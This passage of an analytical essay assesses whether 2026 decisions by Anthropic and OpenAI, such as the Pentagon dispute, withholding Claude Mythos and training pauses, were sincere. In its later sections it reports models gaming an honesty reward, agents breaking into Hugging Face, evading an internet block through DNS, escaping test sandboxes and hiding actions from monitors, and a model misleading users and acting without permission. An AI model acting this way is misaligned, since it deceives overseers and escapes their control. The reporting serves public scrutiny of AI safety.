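On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument was that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings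 that favored the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had announced no decision by early December.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Michael said on CNBC the next day that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work. By then the shares were falling back toward the offer price, and the Trump ally Steve Bannon complained about the timing of the interview.

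### What Anthropic said it would lose

When Anthropic sued, its executives gave sworn estimates of the damage. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Reuters' list of them. The estimates overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

| Business at risk | Executive's estimate | Who swore to it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector |
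| All work for the Defense Department | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
| All public-sector sales, if defense contractors cut ties | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue | Ramasamy |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue | Krishna Rao |

Krishna Rao's largest figure depended on how customers interpreted Hegseth's announcement. A bank that lends to an arms manufacturer, for example, might have thought it had to stop using Claude entirely. Rao said he had adjusted for how likely each customer was to take such an extreme view. He also expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

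Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said one partner had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending hopes of more than $100 million in sales. He said the dispute had also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers had asked what the dispute meant for them.

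Smith's examples add up to about $300 million at most, and most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win. The rest of the several-billion-dollar estimate was a forecast made in the first days after the designation. Anthropic also had a reason to forecast high, because a company seeking an emergency court order usually has to show that it will suffer serious harm that money cannot later repair. Lying under oath is a crime, but it is hard to prove that a prediction of what "could" happen was dishonest.

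Anthropic probably avoided the worst outcome. Lin blocked the ban on doing business with the company within a month, and the remaining designation covers only defense work. Anthropic says it has still lost billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate, not damages set by a court.

### New users and faster growth

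Some of the public sided with Anthropic. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, found that US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday 27 February and by another 51% on Saturday, doubling the daily number. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% that Saturday, after OpenAI's deal, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

Claude had been climbing the rankings before the refusal, however. According to Sensor Tower, it was outside the top 100 at the end of January and in the top 20 for most of February. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements on 8 February that mocked ads in AI chatbots, and had released a new model that month. Claude was already sixth on 25 February, the day before Amodei's statement. The advertisements and the new model can explain why it started from a high position, but probably not why downloads doubled in two days almost three weeks after the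 game. The dispute better explains that jump, although Anthropic's stand, Trump's attack and anger at OpenAI all came in the same two days, and their effects cannot be separated using download figures.

Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April. To account for the whole increase, the refusal would have had to attract about 67 million new subscribers paying $20 a month. A million would have added $240 million, or 1.5% of the increase, and free downloads add no revenue until users subscribe. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and companies buying a programming tool had little reason to choose one that the government had just blacklisted.

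The company was also growing quickly before the dispute. Its run rate rose by more than half in six weeks, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. At that pace it would have reached about $24 billion in early April. Better models and growing demand for coding tools could easily account for the remaining $6 billion. Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation, because a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in one market while adding billions in others.

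### What Anthropic could foresee on 26 February

Anthropic's executives knew on 26 February that they would probably lose the Pentagon contract, and Hegseth had told them that he would go much further. They could not know whether he would, how much it would scare other customers, or how soon a court would step in. They had some reason to think he was bluffing, since in the same meeting he had called Claude's abilities exquisite and threatened to force Anthropic to supply it. They may also have thought that the broadest measures would be illegal, as Lin later held.

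The table below estimates the expected cost by weighing these possibilities. The probabilities are guesses, and the first two losses are based on Anthropic's sworn figures, which may be high. The $3 billion stands in for "multiple billions".

| Outcome as seen on 26 February | Probability | Revenue lost in a year | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loses only its Pentagon work | 40% | $150 million | $60 million |
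| It loses its other public-sector sales too | 40% | $500 million | $200 million |
| Many private customers also leave | 20% | $3 billion | $600 million |
| Total | 100% | | $860 million |

An expected loss of $860 million would have been about 6% of Anthropic's $14 billion revenue run rate. If the worst outcome had only a 5% chance, and losing only the Pentagon work had a 55% chance, the expected loss falls to about $430 million, or 3%. As a share of revenue, both figures are in the same range as the loss Anthropic expected from banning Chinese-owned customers. But the possible losses here were much larger, and Anthropic could not limit them once it had refused.

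To gain financially from consumer goodwill alone, a profit-only lab would have had to expect the refusal to bring in 1.8 to 3.6 million new subscribers who stayed for a year. Amodei could guess that some people would admire the refusal, but he could hardly have counted on that many new subscribers. On 26 February he did not know that OpenAI would sign a deal the next day and give its customers a reason to leave.

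Anthropic also had reasons to refuse that had little to do with new customers. Its lawyers told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and some of its staff had joined because of that purpose. If it had given in, it might have lost researchers who are hard to replace. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, which suggests that the refusal also appealed to people it might want to hire. And if Claude had helped to kill the wrong people, the scandal could have cost the company far more than a $200 million contract. These benefits are hard to measure in dollars, but they could have covered much of the $430 million estimate.

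The government chose the penalties, but Anthropic chose to keep its two exclusions despite them. Michael's email of 4 March shows that a deal was still possible after Hegseth had called his decision final. Anthropic knew by then that the threats were real, so it could expect to lose more by holding out than it could on 26 February. Its conduct in the days after the designation is therefore better evidence of its motive than the original refusal.

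### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's critics argue that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure that the technology will work when they need it.

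The argument is strongest during an operation. A missile-defense officer cannot wait while a lawyer in San Francisco decides whether an interception counts as autonomous warfare. Congress and the courts also have more right than Amodei to set limits on surveillance. As an example of the uncertainty, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to a software supplier. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

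Anthropic can answer that it claimed no right to stop the military from doing anything. It declined to sell its own product for two purposes and offered to help the Pentagon replace it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to punishing Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else. The Pentagon had accepted both exclusions when it signed the 2025 agreement, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force. The critics have a better case against restrictions trained into the model, which can fail unpredictably, than against restrictions written in a contract, which the military can read before it buys.

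Even if the critics are right that Anthropic overstepped, it could have done so sincerely. Hegseth's own complaint about "ideological whims" implies that the company meant what it said.

### Whether the refusal was branding

The other accusation is that Anthropic wanted the publicity. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the company had used the negotiations for its own public relations. Amodei did publish an essay in January calling for red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February, during the talks. Anthropic was also not equally firm about all its commitments, since it rewrote its RSP and withdrew a central pledge in the week of the refusal.

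The private emails are the best evidence against this explanation. Amodei defended the same two exclusions to Michael for weeks before the dispute became public. He also gave up most of the other restrictions, which a company looking for a fight would have had less reason to do. He was still exchanging draft contracts with Michael after the designation, when a company that wanted only public approval could have stopped negotiating. The emails don't rule out that Anthropic was protecting its existing reputation, especially among its own staff. Amodei may also have expected the emails to become public.

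Other suppliers' conduct suggests how a profit-only lab would have behaved. OpenAI signed within hours, and Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If 60% of sincere labs and 15% of profit-only labs would have refused in Anthropic's position, an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of sincerity at 80%. If staff loyalty, reputation and hope that the Pentagon was bluffing would have led 35% of profit-only labs to refuse, the probability would be 63%. This evidence overlaps with the evidence from the Chinese customer ban, since the desire for a reputation for principle could explain both decisions.

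## Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced its most capable model yet, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals and hostile governments could do severe damage with it. The company gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic had far more to lose than OpenAI did when it staged the release of GPT-2, because businesses were already paying Anthropic billions of dollars a year for Claude. But Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to sell Mythos widely, in which case it gave up much less than it seemed to.

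### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time.

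Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic described these examples only after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which keeps them secret but will let outsiders check later that Anthropic had them in April.

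Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to build models with similar abilities before long. Restricting Mythos would give defenders a head start. Anthropic said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview but eventually wanted all its users to have models of that class. First it needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, which it planned to test on a less capable Opus model. The sacrifice it announced was therefore a delay of unknown length. Access widened during the delay to about 200 groups in 15 countries, according to mitchens84, an automated summary of an interview with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

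### How dangerous the model was

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested part of Anthropic's claim. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks of that difficulty before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

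The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never properly reached the industrial part. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, took these results to mean that it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model.

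Some of those doubts weakened within weeks. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the one on the industrial system in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic was evidently right that others would soon have similar abilities, so its restriction could give defenders only a short head start.

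The thousands of flaws are harder to interpret. Any new search tool will find bugs that older tools missed, and there is a lot of old code to search, so finding many bugs does not by itself prove a leap in ability. The more worrying claim, which the institute's tests support, is that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks without human help. Some of the launch partners also sell security products and benefit when customers are alarmed. Simon Willison, an independent developer who sells no such product, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). A sincere lab could reasonably have judged the model too dangerous for immediate release, even though the public could already use a model that got halfway through the simulated attack.

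### The shortage of computing power

The best evidence for a commercial explanation comes from Anthropic itself. In March, it accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos. In the draft, quoted by The Information, Anthropic wrote that the model was "very expensive" to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The company's servers were already struggling to keep up with demand, and its products had become less reliable. In its April announcement, Anthropic gave only the security reason for withholding the model.

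Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the Stratechery newsletter, suggested that limited computing power may have influenced the decision. OpenAI repeated his suggestion to its investors that week, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had ended the year with 1.4. In a separate memo to staff, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing a "strategic mistake" and accused it of building its story on "fear, restriction" and rule by elites, according to The Decoder.

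OpenAI's messages add little support to Thompson's suggestion. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors, so it had reason to present its rival's caution as weakness. It also had no inside knowledge of why Anthropic had restricted Mythos, and the 1.4 gigawatt figure was its own estimate. The leaked draft and the outages are stronger evidence, and they make it likely that Anthropic could not have served Mythos to all its customers in April at a price most of them would pay.

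Thompson described a second commercial pressure in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, which was distillation, mainly by Chinese developers. A model that only vetted partners can use is much harder to copy. Thompson thought Anthropic's conduct was understandable on economic grounds and that the unusual part was how the company justified it.

These motives are compatible with a real fear of cyberattacks. But if the chip shortage alone would have kept Mythos off the market, a lab that cared only about profit would also have withheld it, and could have claimed credit for restraint at no extra cost.

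### What two months of waiting cost

Anthropic released a public model of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. In early April it was selling Claude at a rate of more than $30 billion a year, or about $5 billion over two months. A general release would have increased sales by persuading existing customers to pay more and attracting customers from rivals. Nobody outside the company knows by how much, so the table below uses three guesses.

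| Increase in revenue from an April release | Revenue lost in two months | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 million | $100 million |
| 15% | $750 million | $300 million |
| 30% | $1.5 billion | $600 million |

The last column is again based on costs of 60 cents per dollar of sales. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That figure probably includes the cost of training new models, but Mythos was also unusually expensive to run.

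The estimates assume that Anthropic had spare chips. If every chip was busy, Mythos would have displaced other sales. Chips that earned $100 an hour running Opus might have earned $120 running Mythos, so withholding it would have cost $20 an hour, not $120. A severe shortage could have reduced the loss to almost nothing. The loss could also have been larger, because Anthropic gave no date for a general release. If in April it expected to wait six months, every figure in the table triples.

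Sales to partners probably recovered little of the lost revenue at first, because the credits covered much of the partners' use. At the Mythos price, a request of the average length in Anthropic's 2025 classifier study would cost about 56 cents, so $100 million in credits would pay for nearly 180 million requests. Giving away the credits also cost Anthropic money, and more if it was short of chips, since it could have used the same chips to serve paying customers.

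The value of the publicity is harder to estimate. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also a memorable way to say that it is powerful. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. If the restriction raised that value by even 0.1%, the company's owners gained nearly $1 billion, more than the largest loss of profit in the table. But a model they could use would also have impressed customers and investors, so a general release may have added at least as much value. Amodei later said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, but he gave no figure that outsiders can check.

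In the table's middle row, the lost revenue is 2.5% of a year's sales at the April rate. That is a smaller share than the estimates for the Chinese customer ban or the Pentagon refusal, and Anthropic had more to gain from withholding the model than from either of those decisions.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for anyone with a paid subscription and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners only. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5's safeguards detect distillation attempts and risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these restrictions. In *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI noted that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos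 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons.

Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some legitimate scientific and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). She said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to catch less of this work over time. Anthropic estimated that at least 95% of sessions would not fall back to the weaker model. Within days, it also changed its practice of secretly weakening answers, which had prompted protests.

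The split release is better evidence of motive than the April announcement. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run, with Fable slightly more expensive because of its extra screening. Anthropic sold Fable to the public but kept Mythos restricted. A chip shortage cannot explain that choice, though fear of lawsuits or of the government might. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals but still restricted its most permissive versions. By then, OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to selected testers, so the practice had become less distinctive.

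The June release does not show why Anthropic waited in April, because both obstacles had eased by then. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it now trusted its new guardrails. Its computing deals with SpaceXAI had also begun in May, and Mythos-class models had apparently become cheaper to run. Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. If Opus still cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, Fable cost $10 and $50, which is 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit margin, but the lower price is also consistent with a more efficient model, which Anthropic needed according to the leaked draft.

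The launch also helped the company's finances. Anthropic had confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus on 1 June, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), and a popular new model would improve the sales figures it showed investors. This gave Anthropic a reason to release by June whether or not the safeguards were ready, but it would have had the same reason to release Mythos in April if it had been able to serve the model.

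Internal records could separate the two explanations. If Anthropic's forecasts from March showed enough capacity for a limited public launch, the chip shortage did not force it to withhold the model. If the safeguards passed their tests well before June and the company then waited for chips, the shortage did. It would also help to know whether Anthropic considered selling a small amount of Mythos to whoever would pay most. A lab that cared only about profit and had too few chips would sell access to the highest bidders or reserve it for its most valuable customers. Anthropic allocated access by purpose and gave credits to maintainers of open-source software who would never be large customers, but it also favored several of the richest companies in the world, including its own investors.

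Suppose that 85% of sincere labs would have withheld the model, and that 60% of profit-only labs would have too, because they could not serve it widely. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability of sincerity at 59%. If Anthropic had enough chips, perhaps only 30% of profit-only labs in its position would have withheld the model, and the probability would rise to 74%. The missing records matter more here than in the Pentagon case, where the government stated the threatened costs in advance.

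### What the government imposed

Fable 5 was initially available to the public for three days. McGuire recounts in *The Fable Debacle* that a security researcher reported a partial jailbreak, a way around some of the model's safeguards, and that the US government then used export controls, which the Commerce Department administers, to reverse the release. Anthropic pulled its Mythos-class models on the evening of 12 June and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days later, according to Lutkus (2026) in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

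| Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only | From 7 April | Anthropic |
| Safeguards on Fable 5 | From 9 June | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 for approved partners only | From 9 June | Anthropic |
| 30-day storage of customers' data | From 9 June, eased in September | Anthropic |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | US government |

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $130 million a day in the second quarter, judging by figures in the newsletter thezvi. If Fable 5 would have supplied a tenth of that, the 18-day suspension cost the company up to $230 million in sales, depending on how much customers spent on Opus instead. Because the government imposed this cost, it is not evidence of sincerity.

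Anthropic may have had some discretion over how it complied. Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, so they did not necessarily require cutting off American customers. But a company that sells through websites and cloud providers cannot quickly check every user's nationality, so withdrawing the model from everyone may have been the only safe way to comply.

The episode may also have made candor riskier for AI labs. Anthropic had publicly described Mythos as a danger to national security and briefed US officials on its abilities, which made it easier for the government to justify restricting the model. A lab that says less about its models' dangers might avoid such restrictions. Anthropic knew before the June release that the administration was hostile to it, so it could have foreseen some of this risk, though probably not an order within three days.

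### The data-retention rule

Some customers, including law firms and hospitals, require AI companies not to store their data. Anthropic had agreed to this "zero data retention" for its earlier models. For Fable 5 and other Mythos-class models, it kept every prompt and answer for at least 30 days, regardless of earlier agreements. Customers who objected could stay on older models. The rule also applied to customers who bought Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

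Anthropic said it needed the data to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. An attacker can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, and a company that deletes each one immediately may never see the pattern. Anthropic told customers in its help pages that it logged every time staff looked at the data, that reviewers could not alter the log, and that it deleted the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

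The rule put off the customers with the most sensitive work. According to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though it resells the model. That claim rests on a single secondary source, but other businesses also complained. On 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a replacement system that would eventually offer the privacy of zero retention. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) linked the change to pushback from businesses and to OpenAI's decision to offer zero retention. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* counted the change and a new price as the launch's big win for customers.

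Anthropic acknowledged the problem to investors on page 49 of its *Form S-1* (2026), where thezvi found it discussed among the risks to the business. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. thezvi attributed the slowdown partly to the retention rule, but also to disappointing Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly the summer season. If the rule cost Anthropic between 2% and 5% of third-quarter sales, it lost about $340 million to $840 million. Those percentages don't come from the company, and many of the affected customers probably kept using older Claude models, as the rule allowed.

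Anthropic chose this cost and could foresee at least part of it, since it knew which customers had zero-retention contracts. The rule also benefited Anthropic, because stored conversations help it catch competitors who distill its models, and a serious cyberattack using Fable would have been a commercial disaster. But a lab that cared only about sales would have hesitated to override promises to its largest customers, and OpenAI's offer suggests that a more commercial company saw an advantage in doing the opposite. If half of sincere labs and a quarter of profit-only labs would have imposed the rule, an observer would raise the probability that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 67%.

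Anthropic's retreat after twelve weeks weakens that inference only if the replacement protects people less well. If the replacement can detect misuse without storing conversations, a sincere lab would have switched to it as soon as it was ready. If it cannot, Anthropic gave up some safety to win back customers because it valued the lost sales more than that protection.

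## Training pauses and a shelved release at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, and OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release within weeks. Anthropic gave up sales it could have kept when it turned away Chinese-owned customers. The motives behind the pauses are harder to judge. Most of the pauses came after the labs' own models had broken into other organizations' computers, and a company that cared only about profit might also stop work after that.

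Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The model attempts each task in an "environment", software that may let it run code or contact other computers.

| Lab | What it stopped or gave up | When in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three days of training on Mythos Preview | February | The model was gaming its rewards |
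| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | Faulty environments |
| Anthropic | Most new product features | Early April to early summer | Growing security risks |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk RL environments | August | Break-ins during its own tests |
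| OpenAI | All work in which its most capable models used tools | 20 September to 1 October | An agent that got around an internet block |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Deception and unauthorized actions in tests |

### OpenAI's two pauses

While taking a cybersecurity test in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored access one project at a time.

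On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller training continued. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August it had said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

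OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and explained the restrictions. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first, and more defenders would get them later. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

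The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September. According to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet block by using DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses, to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and all other training, testing and internal use in which its most capable models worked with tools.

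The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI spent part of it having teams of agents attack its own defenses. The agents escaped from isolated test systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used, then resumed training on 1 October. One flaw, in the widely used compression software Brotli, also affected other companies. The pause did not cover OpenAI's products, and the company launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during it (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

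### What a careful profit-only lab would have done

OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. As a rough illustration, a lab with a revenue run rate of $40 billion, whose next model would raise revenue by 10%, would lose about $154 million in sales by releasing that model two weeks late. If the pause also delayed later models, each delay would add a similar loss.

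Continuing would have been risky for any lab, sincere or not. Suppose a second attack would have cost OpenAI $3 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and government restrictions, and that pausing made one 10 percentage points less likely. The pause would then have been worth $300 million to OpenAI, about twice what it cost. These figures are invented, but a company whose software has just attacked another company has reason to stop and find out why, even if it doesn't care about safety.

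No regulator ordered the pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration that it would delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI had seen the government force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, so it had reason to restrict Astra before officials did.

The legal pressure was greater by September. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The attorney general also asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A company in that position can weaken the case for a court order by pausing training voluntarily first. The September pause was much broader than the incident seemed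 to require, which could be a sign of real alarm. The incident was also OpenAI's second containment failure in about ten weeks, and the company had said publicly in August that it was tightening security.

The longer-lasting parts of OpenAI's response are better evidence of its motive. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause ended, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also took on an installment cost, meaning an expense that continues over time. Its new system for monitoring agents uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If OpenAI monitors more than about $770 million of computing a year, the monitoring costs more annually than the $154 million delay in the example. But the monitoring also protects OpenAI from further scandals, so a lab that cared only about profit might have paid for it too.

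Outsiders have limited ways to check any of this. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

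If 95% of sincere labs and 80% of profit-only labs would have paused as OpenAI did, the pause should raise an observer's estimate that OpenAI was sincere from 50% to only 54%. Failing to pause would have been much stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 20%.

### Anthropic's pauses and its reassigned engineers

Anthropic paused some testing and training in summer 2026 after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cyber tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the evaluations and most RL had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or a better monitor.

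These pauses probably required little sacrifice. Cyber evaluations are themselves safety tests, so halting them does little to set a lab back unless a release has to wait for the results. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after it published the post, so any delay cannot have been long. The RL pause matters more, but the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged it smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic also disclosed its pauses two weeks after OpenAI announced its own, by which time staying silent might have looked worse than disclosing them.

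Anthropic's decisions in the spring are more interesting because they came before the summer's incidents, when it had no public embarrassment to repair. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. By thezvi's account, the company spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. That works out to over $40 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a quarter of that went to this run, discarding three days cost about $30 million.

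In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and had accidentally trained some models on their own private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and removed those until their owners fixed them.

Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year, 150 engineers cost about $15 million for three months. The larger cost was the features customers didn't get, but Anthropic has published no estimate of it.

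A lab that cared only about profit had good reasons to do the same. Mythos had made Anthropic a more attractive target for thieves, its products were suffering outages, and it had accidentally published a draft about the model in March. Models that learn to cheat in training also make worse products. But Anthropic stopped most feature development while its sales were growing extremely fast, and it seems not to have publicized the decision until much later. If 70% of sincere labs and 45% of profit-only labs would have done this, the probability that Anthropic was sincere rises from 50% to 61%.

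### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI treated this decision as separate from the training pause then under way.

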